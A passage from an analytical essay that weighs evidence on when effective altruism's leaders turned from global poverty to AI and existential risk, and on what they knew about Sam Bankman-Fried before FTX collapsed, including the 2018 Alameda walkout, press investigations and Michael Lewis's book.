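MacAskill, who then used the surname Crouch, left the most useful record of any founder. In May 2012 he listed extinction risk beside global poverty, abortion and animal suffering in *How to be a high impact philosopher*, on the public blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre. The next month he wrote on Felicifia that new effective altruists tended to start with poverty or animals, and that the arguments about existential risk then often convinced them. Gleiberman cites this post as proof of early commitment. It is good evidence that MacAskill approved of people moving towards existential risk, but it describes recruits who did so only after starting with other causes.

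That November, in *Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, and Meta-Charity*, MacAskill asked LessWrong readers for donations. He said Giving What We Can dealt only with global poverty, while 80,000 Hours was open to any cause that might do a lot of good. In a survey of 26 80,000 Hours members, about nine (34%) planned to give to existential risk and about sixteen (61%) to poverty.

In *Responses to questions on donating to 80k, GWWC, EAA and LYCS* (2012), MacAskill answered a reader who asked why so many of the group's members cared about existential risk. He said the group had drawn many early members from the existential-risk network, and he guessed that the share who cared about it would fall to about 10% in the long run. That guess counts against the view that he was running a scheme to convert people to the cause, since he would then have expected the share to rise. He added that the most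 dedicated members were more likely to worry about existential risk, and that the share would grow considerably if a really clear opportunity for donors appeared. The Centre had no organisation devoted to existential risk, though he thought it "not unlikely" that demand would produce one.

The line that critics quote most often comes from the comments under the November appeal. A reader had raised the "poor meat eater problem", which is the worry that people saved from malaria will go on to eat meat and so cause more suffering among animals than the good done by saving them. MacAskill answered with a rough sum:

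- the benefit to the person saved is N
- the harm to farm animals might be −10N, but would end within a few centuries as substitutes replaced factory farming
- the benefit from slightly faster technological progress might be 1,000N, because it would last as long as civilisation

So saving the life was still worthwhile. He added in brackets that, if one takes the arguments about existential risk seriously, reducing that risk "dwarfed" relieving poverty.

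The calculation before the bracketed remark is more revealing than the remark itself, which is conditional. It shows that by late 2012 MacAskill placed almost all the value of saving a life from malaria in its effect on the far future, and he cited Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" as his authority. This is hard to reconcile with the statements Gleiberman collects from his promotion of *What We Owe the Future* ten years later. MacAskill said then that he took a long time to come round to longtermism, that helping unknown future people had at first left him cold, and that he had tried to write the case that would have convinced him a decade earlier. The first two statements may well be true of 2009. But he was already using the argument on LessWrong a decade before the book, even if using it in a comment thread is a smaller step than reorganising his work around it. Reporters who wrote in 2022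 that he had come to longtermism late were partly repeating his own account.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Holden Karnofsky's record suggests the opposite, and it matters more for understanding the funding because he came to run the largest funder. In May 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute on LessWrong, in which he advised against donating to it. He objected, among other things, that the institute had concentrated on AI that acts on its own, when people could instead build advanced AI as a tool, much as mapping software suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind on three issues, including the importance of the risks from advanced AI.

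Meanwhile, Karnofsky had been loosening his approach to evidence. In 2011 GiveWell, which had recommended only proven charities, started GiveWell Labs to look at unproven ones. GiveWell explained on its blog that its traditional research was reaching diminishing returns, because it had searched thoroughly and doubted there were many more charities as good as its top ones. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. Open Philanthropy began working on AI in 2015 and made it a priority in 2016. That year Karnofsky wrote an essay on "hits-based" giving, which Quillette treats as the key to the whole turn. He said that Open Philanthropy would back projects more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough, and warned that close ties among people working on a cause could make the funder less objective.

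Gleiberman sees the loosening of evidence standards as part of a later rewriting of history, in which leaders began to say that strict evidence had never been essential. Gleiberman's main evidence is that Karnofsky told GiveWell's board he had "never believed" evidence was the only path to doing the most good. But he said this in January 2013, before Open Philanthropy existed, so he can hardly have made it up to excuse the later move to AI. The remark shows that bed nets were never a matter of principle for him. It doesn't show whether he was secretly committed to AI, but his public case against the leading AI risk charity eight months earlier suggests that he wasn't.

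### The argument that poverty was a mask

Gleiberman observed the movement online for four years without taking part and collected more than 12,000 public documents, of which the paper analyses 4,836. The documentary work is careful. For example, when the Centre for Effective Altruism stopped answering questions about whether it had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, Gleiberman obtained the title deeds from the land registry.

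Gleiberman's argument starts from the vagueness of phrases such as "doing good", which meant helping poor people to the public but increasingly meant preventing an AI catastrophe to committed members. Introductory material uses "impartiality" to mean that a child's life counts equally wherever the child lives, while committed members use it to mean that a life counts equally whenever it is lived, including the lives of the billions of people not yet born. Because the words stay the same, recruits who have accepted the familiar claim find the stranger one easier to accept, an effect Gleiberman calls a "credibility bridge".

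The Centre similarly described its own outreach as a funnel, with a wide audience at the top and a small committed core at the bottom. The movement's 2017 survey reported that concern about poverty usually attracted newcomers and that AI became more appealing with time and exposure.

The strongest single document is a 2011 conversation on the forum Felicifia. A user called utilitymonster, who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, was discussing the group that became 80,000 Hours with a high-school student. The student had noticed that the group only talked about lives saved. Utilitymonster said this was exactly right, and that the group should talk about lives saved in public, let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk, and direct resources there if an excellent opportunity arose. Gleiberman gives good reasons to believe that the user really was a leader, including that Ord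 and MacAskill posted on the same forum and never questioned the claim. The exchange predates the founding of the Centre and explicitly describes a public face.

It is still one leader's opinion in a chat with a student. About a year earlier, in another Felicifia thread, *Utilitarian careers?*, the same user had recommended getting rich in finance and giving the money away. The alternatives included medical research on tropical diseases and jobs at places like GiveWell. Utilitymonster also estimated in 2011 that only 10% to 15% of Giving What We Can's general membership was heavily interested in existential risk.

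Most of the other quotations are later. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he valued the rest of effective altruism only for drawing people into "the actual plot", and in 2015 that existential risk could not be the movement's public face. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI risk charities like himself agreed on being "kind of quiet" about it in public. Jonas Vollmer, who had helped to run the fundraising group Raising for Effective Giving, said in 2018 that the group put long-term causes first but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities. Vollmer's remark is the most damaging because it is about a gap between what an organisation wanted and what it asked donors to fund. Yudkowsky was speaking for himself, and he founded an AI institute, not an effective altruist charity.

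The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* after Bankman-Fried's sentencing in March 2024. It uses this material to accuse the founders of planning "from day one" to mislead donors and new members. Gleiberman's first paper doesn't go that far, and says that everyone working in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good. The companion paper is harsher and calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the project of using technology to surpass human limits. Weiss-Blatt also borrows that phrase.

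Techdirt's article leaves out words that affect the meaning of two quotations. It gives MacAskill's "dwarfed" remark in full in the middle, but its conclusion drops the "if" and presents the rest as his settled view. It also cuts Yudkowsky's statement that "animal altruism" couldn't be the public face either, without marking the gap. In the full quotation, he advises the movement to lead with the one cause that everybody understands, which is less sinister than hiding AI in particular.

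### Objections to the mask

The obvious reply is that people who wanted to hide these views would not have published them. Anyone could read Felicifia, LessWrong and the Uehiro Centre's blog, and Gleiberman worked entirely from public sources. An early edition of the *EA Handbook* printed a chapter called "Preventing Human Extinction" alongside GiveWell's advice on charities. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose argument about saving a drowning child had inspired the movement's poverty work, wrote the chapter with two co-authors. Singer's own 2015 book on effective altruism also ended with a chapter on Bostrom's arguments and Yudkowsky's institute.

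This answers the charge of secrecy but not the charge of misleading emphasis. Someone who met the movement through MacAskill's TEDx talk or his column in the business magazine Quartz would not have gone looking for old forum threads. Insiders also complained. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, found that leaders mostly thought the far future was the most promising area. He said, admitting to some exaggeration, that the gap between this view and the introductory material somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church". The blogger Ozy Brennan objected in 2017 that people who gave only to Yudkowsky's institute were writing introductions full of poverty examples. By 2019 a guide for local groups warned organisers that mentioning only the popular causes could feel like a "bait and switch", which suggests that some people had felt misled.

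The poverty work was also real. By March 2012 Giving What We Can had moved $1.7 million to development charities and collected $68 million in pledges, using volunteer time that MacAskill valued at $170,000. Insiders took the work seriously among themselves, too. In November 2012 Felicifia's members debated in *GiveWell's New Top Charities (And Proposed Split!)* (2012) whether it made sense to divide a donation among three charities, a question they would not have needed to settle if the poverty work were only a front.

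Disagreements within the movement are the most serious problem for the claim that its turn to AI risk was planned from the start. Besides Karnofsky, the sceptics included Peter Hurford, who wrote three LessWrong posts in mid-2013 explaining his doubts about work on existential risk and the far future, according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*. Hurford, now Peter Wildeford, later became an adviser at an AI policy institute. Jeff Kaufman, a donor and software engineer, argued at the movement's 2015 conference that effective altruists should prioritise global poverty, and published the talk as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). In *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"* (2022), he wrote that he was unhappy with how he had treated existential risk. Both men's views later shifted, but their earlier positions are recorded in dated, public sources.

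Gleiberman accepts that the leaders disagreed, but says that the views of an inner circle kept winning. He also distinguishes "grassroots effective altruists", who take the movement to be about poverty, from people for whom membership is a core part of their identity. This distinction is useful, but it makes the thesis hard to disprove, since a member who cares mainly about poverty can be dismissed as someone who hasn't understood the movement. The choice of documents also favours the thesis. Gleiberman gave priority to posts by leaders and to posts about outreach and messaging, and any organisation's posts about outreach would include discussion of how to market it.

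### Members and money

If the turn was real, it should show up in what members wanted and what funders paid for. The 2012 survey of 26 people is too small to be strong evidence, and MacAskill himself thought it unrepresentative. The 2017 survey is better evidence that individuals moved from poverty towards AI, although the same pattern can arise if people who care about poverty leave and people who care about AI stay. The gap that Rethink Priorities found between highly engaged members and the rest also fits this pattern. The difference Gleiberman described between the core and the rest therefore exists, but the surveys don't show whether anyone engineered it.

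Careers advice in effective altruism shifted further towards AI than the movement's members did. In 2012, 80,000 Hours told LessWrong that it was open to any high-impact cause. Since 2016 it has put AI at or near the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems. In September 2025 its website listed power-seeking AI systems first, AI-enabled power grabs second and global health seventh. High Impact Engineers, a group that advises engineers on careers, now says that 80,000 Hours focuses mostly on AI risk.

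MacAskill's answers of November 2012 contain an early budget, which makes a useful starting point for the money. The Centre's four organisations planned to spend about $458,000 between April 2012 and the end of 2013:

| Organisation | Cause | Planned spending | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Any | $190,000 | 41% |
| Giving What We Can | Global poverty | $140,000 | 31% |
| The Life You Can Save | Global poverty | $76,000 | 17% |
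| Effective Animal Activism | Animal welfare | $52,000 | 11% |

Nearly half the budget was for organisations that could work only on poverty, and none was for an organisation devoted to existential risk. Someone arguing that the commitment came early could point to 80,000 Hours, the largest budget item, whose members were unusually interested in existential risk.

The later figures come from different funders and do not form a continuous series. Hao's figures show AI safety funding rising steeply in 2021, but Bajekal's show that longtermist grants of all kinds were still little more than a quarter of Open Philanthropy's total that year. The rest did not all go to global health, since Open Philanthropy also funds animal welfare and scientific research. Cumulative totals were also higher for health. At the end of 2023, Quillette put GiveWell's transfers to charities at over $1 billion and Open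 Philanthropy's spending on AI risk at hundreds of millions. These totals fit badly with Quillette's own portrayal of a movement abandoning the poor, though they do not show how the yearly split was changing.

Effective altruists argued over the same question. In April 2022 the forum writer Nathan Young responded to a claim on Twitter that the movement had deprioritised global development. The claim turned out to be false, but it had resonated with people, so Young (2022) asked readers for data in *EA and Global Poverty. Let's Gather Evidence*. Funding for poverty reduction could keep growing while attention, jobs and prestige moved to AI, and people working in the movement would notice the shift in attention first.

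The record supports the early-commitment story for a small number of people. Ord and Beckstead were working on or close to existential risk before the movement had a name, and MacAskill was reasoning in longtermist terms by the end of 2012. At least one leader recommended poverty as the movement's public face in 2011, and introductory material in the following years gave newcomers a poor idea of what many leaders thought, but the documents do not show a founding plan to deceive. The late-turn story is right about Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours, and many ordinary members, but it wrongly dates the founders' interest in extinction to the arrival of the technology billionaires. A reporter who wants one date for the turn could defend 2016, when Open Philanthropy made AI a priority and 80,000 Hours moved it up its list, as long as they explain that some of the founders had made that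 turn years earlier.

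## What movement leaders knew about Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried ran two companies. Alameda Research, which he and Tara Mac Aulay started in autumn 2017, traded cryptocurrency on its own account. FTX, which opened in spring 2019, was an exchange where other people traded, and unlike a bank it was not supposed to lend out their deposits. Investors valued it at $40 billion by the end of 2021. In late 2022 someone leaked Alameda's balance sheet, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them. Bankman-Fried had been spending their deposits on Alameda's trades, his own investments and political donations, and more than $8 billion was gone. A New York jury convicted him on seven counts on 2 November 2023, as the New Statesman (2023) noted in an article that also asked how much MacAskill had known. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, the same week that Bankman-Fried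 applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reported that the judges found the evidence of his role "robust", so his claim that he could have repaid everyone made no difference.

### The walkout of April 2018

Most of what the movement's leaders could have known came from a dispute at Alameda a year before FTX opened. Alameda was an effective altruist project from the start. Mac Aulay had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the founders planned to give away half the profits, and almost all the early staff came from the movement. The first money also came from the movement. Luke Ding, a former currency trader, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, lent $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency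 ether.

Within months, staff could not say how much money the firm had. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer there, told TIME that Bankman-Fried kept pushing for more trades than anyone could account for, and that he treated the firm's own capital and its trading capital as "all one pool". Colleagues believed he had agreed to keep only 40% of the company and had then registered himself as its sole owner.

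In early April 2018 four executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley. They offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive and said they would quit if he refused. He sat in silence, walked out, and came back the next day to say no. All four resigned, and about half of the 30 employees left too. In a planning document for the meeting, the executives accused him of "gross negligence", of misreporting numbers and of failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain".

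Several people have since confirmed the walkout. Mac Aulay wrote on Twitter in November 2022 that she and others had left partly over "risk management and business ethics". MacAskill described the same ultimatum, but misdated it to 2017, in a podcast interview with Greenberg (2024), *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF/FTX scandal?*

The reasons for the walkout are less clear. One person who left wrote on the movement's forum that Bankman-Fried was simply a bad manager who never prepared for their meetings, and that Alameda had earned less than it would have by buying and holding bitcoin. This person checked the agenda for the confrontation and found nothing about hiding a misplaced transfer from investors, an episode Michael Lewis describes in *Going Infinite*. People probably left for different reasons, but someone who heard only about the bad management would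 have learned much less about Bankman-Fried than someone who heard about the lying.

### Four investigations

Semafor published its investigation on 18 November 2022, about a week after FTX filed for bankruptcy. It reported that in 2018 the trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism had considered allegations that Bankman-Fried used unethical business practices at Alameda, and had taken no action. That claim came from one unnamed person. Mac Aulay's tweet supported only the separate claim that staff had left over ethics. In a passage marked as their own view, the reporters added that MacAskill had "ignored red flags", but a source describing the trustees as a group is not enough to support that. They also included the counterargument that the Centre lacked the expertise to weigh such allegations.

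Semafor's article also reports that Ben Delo, another cryptocurrency donor to the Centre, had faced American charges over money-laundering controls at his exchange, BitMEX. The Centre responded by hiring a firm to research everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. It announced this in February 2021, so it had a policy on risky donors before Bankman-Fried became a major donor.

Tiku's article in the Washington Post, published a day before Semafor's, charged instead that the movement had "shielded" Bankman-Fried from scrutiny. That could be true whatever its leaders had heard, because people can lend a fraudster their good name without knowing about the fraud. MacAskill came close to accepting the charge in a statement quoted in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023). He said that some of FTX's goodwill came from ideas he had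 spent his career promoting, and wrote, "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed." FTX's advertisements had also used the connection, with Bankman-Fried saying he was in crypto to make "the biggest global impact for good". It is harder to show that people would have looked more closely at FTX without this connection, since Sequoia and BlackRock invested in it despite having strong financial reasons to check.

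In December 2022 Lewis-Kraus published extracts in the New Yorker from a private Slack channel used by senior figures in the movement. That July, a contributor to the channel had passed on a remark from a government official in Washington. The official had been investigating someone for a type of crime the article does not identify, and had found that this person was on the Centre's board, or ran effective altruism "or something". The contributor said the remark was about Bankman-Fried and that some people believed he regularly broke laws to make money.

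This remark is the closest thing to a warning of crime in any of the four investigations, and it came only four months before the collapse. It is weak evidence, because it reached the channel secondhand, the contributor admitted to having no data on how likely trouble was, and the official's information about the board was three years out of date. The contributor mostly treated it as a public relations problem, which did little to improve Lewis-Kraus's opinion of the movement's leaders.

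Lewis-Kraus argued that the leaders cared so much about having the right ideas that they gave too little weight to signs of bad character. His evidence included a message from Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours saying that "our great virtue is being right". But Wiblin was complaining about the New Yorker's August profile, not excusing a donor. Lewis-Kraus's verdict was milder than some of his evidence might suggest. He thought the leaders had behaved "more or less normally", much as the venture capitalists had, while believing themselves exceptional.

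One forum reader replied that every prominent person attracts accusations, because even someone who seems honest in 99.9% of their dealings will collect many complaints if they deal with enough people. This is a fair point about gossip in 2022, but a weaker one about the complaints in 2018, which came from a co-founder and other colleagues in a firm of 30.

Charlotte Alter's investigation for TIME, published on 15 March 2023, is the most detailed account. She used documents from the time and interviews with seven people, most of them anonymous because they feared retaliation or legal trouble. Four people with knowledge of the discussions said Mac Aulay and others had warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried, starting in the weeks before the April 2018 confrontation. Mac Aulay questioned Bankman-Fried's honesty, his manoeuvring for full ownership and his relationships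 with subordinates. Sources also said MacAskill and Beckstead repeatedly heard that Bankman-Fried refused to adopt standard business practices. Alter also saw an email whose writer said they had raised doubts about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness directly with MacAskill, who had dismissed them as "rumor".

Alter acknowledged that nobody she interviewed accused the leaders of a crime, and that none of those who gave the warnings had reported a specific crime or foreseen anything on the scale of FTX. The headline, which stated that leaders "Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried", didn't specify what the warnings were about, so people who read no further could easily have assumed they were about fraud.

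MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer her detailed questions, citing an inquiry that had begun in December 2022. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, had commissioned the inquiry and also declined to comment. Karnofsky and the Centre did not respond. Many readers took the silence as a bad sign. But MacAskill (2024) writes in *Personal reflections on FTX* that he had a blog post ready that March, and that Mintz, the law firm running the inquiry, feared it would influence witnesses and came close to saying it would resign if he published it.

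A forum commenter called Jason argued under MacAskill's post that silence can still be informative. Suppose a person would have a 75% chance of denying a damaging claim if it were false, and no chance if it were true. Silence is then four times as likely when the claim is true, and a reader who started at even odds should move to an 80% chance that it is true. But if lawyers forbid all comment, an innocent person stays silent too, and the ratio falls to about one. MacAskill's silence in March 2023 is therefore very weak evidence either way.

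### What became of the claims

Readers of these articles tended to merge three claims for which the evidence is quite different: that the leaders had heard Bankman-Fried was dishonest, that they had evidence of fraud, and that they took his money regardless.

| Claim | Reported by | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff left Alameda in 2018 partly over ethics | Semafor | Confirmed |
| Leaders heard complaints about Bankman-Fried from people who left | TIME | Confirmed for MacAskill |
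| The complaints to MacAskill were about dishonesty | TIME | Disputed, but probably true |
| MacAskill threatened Mac Aulay | TIME | Disputed |
| Leaders debated Bankman-Fried's place on the Centre's board | TIME | Largely confirmed |
| MacAskill helped run an internal investigation in 2019 | TIME | Unresolved |
| An official suspected Bankman-Fried of a crime by July 2022 | New Yorker | Unresolved |
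| Leaders knew about the fraud at FTX | None of the four | No evidence |

### Warnings about dishonesty

MacAskill told Greenberg that after the split he was mainly in touch with people who had left. They called Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management and unwilling to accept a lower return when he could double down. MacAskill's written account adds that they thought he handled conflict badly. These complaints are all about competence or temperament, but TIME's sources said that Mac Aulay had specifically questioned Bankman-Fried's honesty. A forum reader asked MacAskill to explain the difference.

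MacAskill asked several people who had left Alameda, or reduced their investment in it, to check a draft of his account, and they told him it was accurate. This is good evidence for what he says about them, but it doesn't rule out that someone else told him something harsher. The email whose writer said MacAskill had dismissed their worries as "rumor" dates from the time, whereas he was recalling the conversations about six years later and got the year of the split wrong on the podcast. Although the email gives only its writer's version of a conversation, it makes it likely that MacAskill heard doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty as well as his management. The published evidence about Beckstead and Karnofsky is weaker because it consists mostly of what unnamed sources told TIME.

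Bouscal, a close friend and former partner of Mac Aulay, said that MacAskill had "basically threatened" her during a phone call in late 2018. Bouscal was waiting with her at Stockholm airport at the time. MacAskill said he later contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation had been tense but did not think he had meant to intimidate anyone. MacAskill also remembered the conversation as being about something other than Alameda. Both accounts are second-hand reports of what Mac Aulay thought.

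MacAskill's account supports the claim that leaders discussed removing Bankman-Fried from the Centre's board. He asked the investor closest to the dispute whether Bankman-Fried should go, and was told there was no need. An employee later suggested removing him, partly because the Centre now employed former Alameda staff who were unhappy with him and partly because he brought no special skills. Bankman-Fried stepped down in 2019, when the Centre began to reform its board. One person told TIME that MacAskill helped conduct an internal investigation that year, which this explanation does not mention.

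### Evidence of fraud

Prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, so nobody who left Alameda in April 2018 could have reported it. The trial evidence also suggests that the movement's leaders did not know about it. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, three of Bankman-Fried's senior colleagues, pleaded guilty and testified that only they and he had known, according to Halperin (2023), the lawyer who led the Mintz inquiry. Cooperating witnesses generally get shorter sentences for helping to convict other people, so these three had a strong incentive to implicate a prominent movement leader if they could.

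Mintz reached the same conclusion after its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. The investigation ended in September 2023, and that December Effective Ventures' *EV updates* announced that the firm had found no evidence that any employee, project leader or trustee knew of the fraud. Halperin, who had spent 11 years as a federal prosecutor in the office that tried Bankman-Fried, publicly vouched for the summary.

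The inquiry has weaknesses as public evidence. Effective Ventures chose and paid the firm and has refused to publish any details, saying that doing so could expose people who spoke in confidence and waive legal privileges. The announced finding covers only people at Effective Ventures, so it does not cover Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy. It also leaves out what the trustees had heard about Bankman-Fried's character, although Effective Ventures acknowledged that knowledge of crime "isn't the only concern".

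Jason pointed out that Bankman-Fried may have defrauded Alameda's investors well before he took any money from FTX's customers, if he misreported numbers to those investors in 2018, as the planning document alleged. TIME did not establish which leaders, if any, saw that document. Mintz's published finding concerns the crimes in the 2023 conviction, so it does not settle whether anyone at Effective Ventures had reason to suspect the possible earlier fraud.

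The Charity Commission, a British regulator, examined whether Effective Ventures had protected itself against financial and reputational damage after FTX collapsed. It was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly and dealt with conflicts of interest. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of "no wrongdoing", but the inquiry was not about the 2018 warnings, so the report does not clear anyone over them.

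MacAskill says he has searched his memory for signs of fraud and found little. In mid-2022 Bankman-Fried told Beckstead he would donate less than planned, though still about $100 million over the next year. In the Bahamas that September, Michael Lewis mentioned that Bankman-Fried was trying to raise money from Saudi investors. MacAskill found this odd enough to ask Singh, FTX's head of engineering, whether anything was wrong with the company, and Singh said no.

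Other people in the movement had noticed more. One replied to MacAskill that in November 2021 they had estimated a 10% chance per year that FTX customers would lose money, and had lowered this to 5% the following March. This person was worried about hacks and bad investments, not theft. They had also warned others that FTX was spending recklessly, including on buying its own tokens to hold up the price. They thought that several people each had some of the information, and that most of it may never have reached MacAskill because many saw him as a supporter of Bankman-Fried.

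Whether the 2018 complaints should have made anyone suspect fraud depends partly on what causes fraud. Greenberg had interviewed people who called Bankman-Fried very manipulative, and suspected that he felt little guilt or empathy, which would make fraud more likely. MacAskill prefers the work of Eugene Soltes, a Harvard Business School professor who argues that white-collar criminals often don't think about what they are doing and get no feedback to stop them. According to a listener's summary, *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF and EA*, MacAskill also blamed hubris more than calculation. If Soltes is right, bad character is a poor predictor of fraud. But the people who left Alameda also complained about missing records and mixed pools of money. On his theory, those complaints should have been more worrying than those about Bankman-Fried's character, because good controls stop ordinary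 people from drifting into crime.

### Why they took the money

MacAskill says he was out of touch with Bankman-Fried in 2020 and contacted him in early 2021, after Bankman-Fried's billions had become public, mainly to find out whether he still meant to give them away. By the end of 2021 Beckstead was running the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill began advising it, unpaid, in January 2022.

He gives several reasons why the 2018 split did not deter him. The investor closest to the dispute had kept some money in Alameda. The people who left had predicted that the company would fail, but it had become enormously successful. Some of them then advised the Future Fund, took its grants or kept much of their savings on FTX. One former employee wrote in March 2023 that they had "conceded epistemic defeat" about Bankman-Fried long before the collapse.

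These reasons explain why people relaxed, but the second is a bad one. Alameda's success disproved the prediction that it would fail, but not the claim that Bankman-Fried lied, since a dishonest company can make money for years. A forum commenter also attacked the third reason, arguing that former critics who worked with FTX again had moved closer to a great deal of money, so their behaviour was weak evidence of what they believed. That argument is persuasive about those who took grants, but much less so about those who kept their savings on the exchange, because they stood to lose heavily if they were wrong.

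One of TIME's sources, who had worked closely with MacAskill, thought that if Bankman-Fried had not been so rich, "nobody would have given him another chance". MacAskill's own chronology makes this plausible. The same source called it greed, but no published document can confirm that motive. The evidence does support the more modest claim that MacAskill took on the role knowing that former colleagues distrusted Bankman-Fried, having persuaded himself that their complaints were out of date.

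MacAskill's endorsements of Bankman-Fried are harder to defend than his acceptance of the money. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for him, and MacAskill replied "Very much so!", according to texts released in a lawsuit. Yet he pushed to keep FTX's name off the Future Fund because he thought a foundation should not be tied to a crypto company.

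MacAskill has also been inconsistent about how close he was to Bankman-Fried. He told Greenberg that they had met alone about half a dozen times and never simply as friends. But his invitation to a dinner for his book in August 2022 named the host as "my friend, Sam Bankman-Fried". In a later interview with Mounk, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, he said that his friendship with Bankman-Fried was a matter of "great shame". He now thinks that nobody should rely on a powerful person's good character, and that institutions need oversight and checks instead.

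Effective Ventures has paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, its American chief executive, Robinson (2024), wrote that he could not tell how much effort the charity had put into researching donors before the collapse. It now checks anyone likely to give more than $50,000 and puts more weight on judgements of character. He doubts that even this would have exposed the fraud, because he thinks that would have taken expert financial audits. He is probably right, but the 2018 warnings about Bankman-Fried were largely about his character, and the new policy would have given the charity a reason to act on them without proof of a crime.

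Robinson also explained why he was not convinced that a further inquiry was worthwhile. The Mintz investigation and related work had cost over $750,000 in legal fees. People with useful information would have legal and reputational reasons to withhold it, and an investigator who promised them anonymity could not then publish enough to convince sceptics. Publishing in full the emails that TIME saw would do more than another inquiry to show what MacAskill heard in 2018.

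## Michael Lewis's Going Infinite

Michael Lewis had closer access to Bankman-Fried than any of the reporters who investigated those warnings. He was already famous for his Wall Street books *Liar's Poker* and *The Big Short*. *Going Infinite* came out on 3 October 2023, the day Bankman-Fried's trial opened in New York. Several chapters deal with effective altruism, so many readers probably first learned about the movement from the book.

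Lewis met Bankman-Fried because a friend who was thinking of swapping shares with him wanted Lewis's opinion of his character. After a walk with Bankman-Fried, Lewis was won over and told the friend to do whatever Bankman-Fried wanted, adding, "What could possibly go wrong?" He admits in the book that he had not begun to answer his friend's question about who Bankman-Fried was.

Lewis started his research in spring 2022, according to Ricki Heicklen, who reviewed the book for Asterisk, a magazine close to the movement. He therefore had about six months with Sam Bankman-Fried as a celebrated billionaire, and then nearly a year to rethink what he had seen. Lewis writes that even in the last days of October 2022 an observer would have had no sense that anything was wrong. Heicklen's main complaint is that Lewis never asks why he himself didn't notice.

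In January 2022 Heicklen decided to leave Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had started his career, for a crypto firm in the Bahamas that he was funding. A lawyer who knew about financial fraud helped her write a few dozen questions for the firm, and within hours of receiving them the firm told her not to come in the next day. She flew to the Bahamas anyway that May and soon had a job at a nonprofit that the FTX Foundation funded. These ties, which she discloses, give her inside knowledge and perhaps also a reason to explain the affair by incentives that could have swayed anyone.

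### The movement as Lewis describes it

Lewis dates MacAskill's lunch with Bankman-Fried to autumn 2012, the start of Bankman-Fried's junior year, which supports Bajekal's date over TIME's. The invitation was unexpected, and Bankman-Fried never learned how MacAskill had found him. Lewis guesses that it was through Bankman-Fried's posts on utilitarian message boards, which is plausible because MacAskill used such boards too. MacAskill then told a small group of Harvard students to judge their 80,000 working hours by the number of lives they saved. He also told Lewis that the movement attracts the same people as a physics PhD programme, with "levels of autism ten times the average", though this is his impression rather than a measurement.

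Lewis's most interesting claim in these chapters is that effective altruism could produce the trust Bankman-Fried needed to hire traders, which Wall Street firms could not. A crypto firm trades around the clock, so he needed at least five more traders, and any employee could have sent the coins to a private account without anyone knowing who had done it. Lewis calls the supply of willing effective altruists Bankman-Fried's "secret weapon". Alameda even sent money to members of the movement in particular countries and had them send it back, to profit from differences in crypto prices.

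The early staff list supports Lewis's account of recruitment, but half of those employees quit in April 2018 because they no longer trusted Bankman-Fried. Shared beliefs had helped him hire quickly but had not kept the accounts in order. Heicklen adds that the people most alarmed by missing money left in the walkout, and that those who stayed or joined later were more trusting, more comfortable with dubious conduct, or not told what was happening. By Lewis's account, Bankman-Fried also hired fewer effective altruists after that.

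The book then turns to the Bahamas and the four people who gave FTX's money away. Nick Beckstead ran the team. Avital Balwit had turned down a Rhodes scholarship, first to manage Carrick Flynn's campaign for Congress and then to work for the fund. Leopold Aschenbrenner had entered Columbia University at 15 and had just declined a place at Yale Law School. Lewis calls MacAskill their "spiritual guru", though MacAskill says he was an unpaid adviser. Nishad Singh told Lewis that they were finally going to stop talking about doing good and start doing it. The team had given away $30 million in 2021 and was on pace for $300 million in 2022 and $1 billion in 2023, but FTX failed before anyone could test the last two figures.

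Lewis often writes "the effective altruists" when he means Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Singh. The four met through the movement, and the phrase distinguishes them from FTX's other senior staff. But the same chapters also describe effective altruism in general, so a reader can easily attribute the habits of four people in a penthouse to thousands of donors. On the movement's forum, one reader thought the phrase was harmless shorthand, and another replied that Lewis could have chosen a different label and that this one kept readers aware of the connection with the movement.

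George Lerner, a psychiatrist who moved to the Bahamas to work for FTX, had been treating about 20 effective altruists. He tells Lewis that many of them chose not to have children because it would reduce their impact on the world. Lewis treats this observation as true of the whole movement, though 20 people who sought out the same psychiatrist are a poor sample of it.

### Who talked to him

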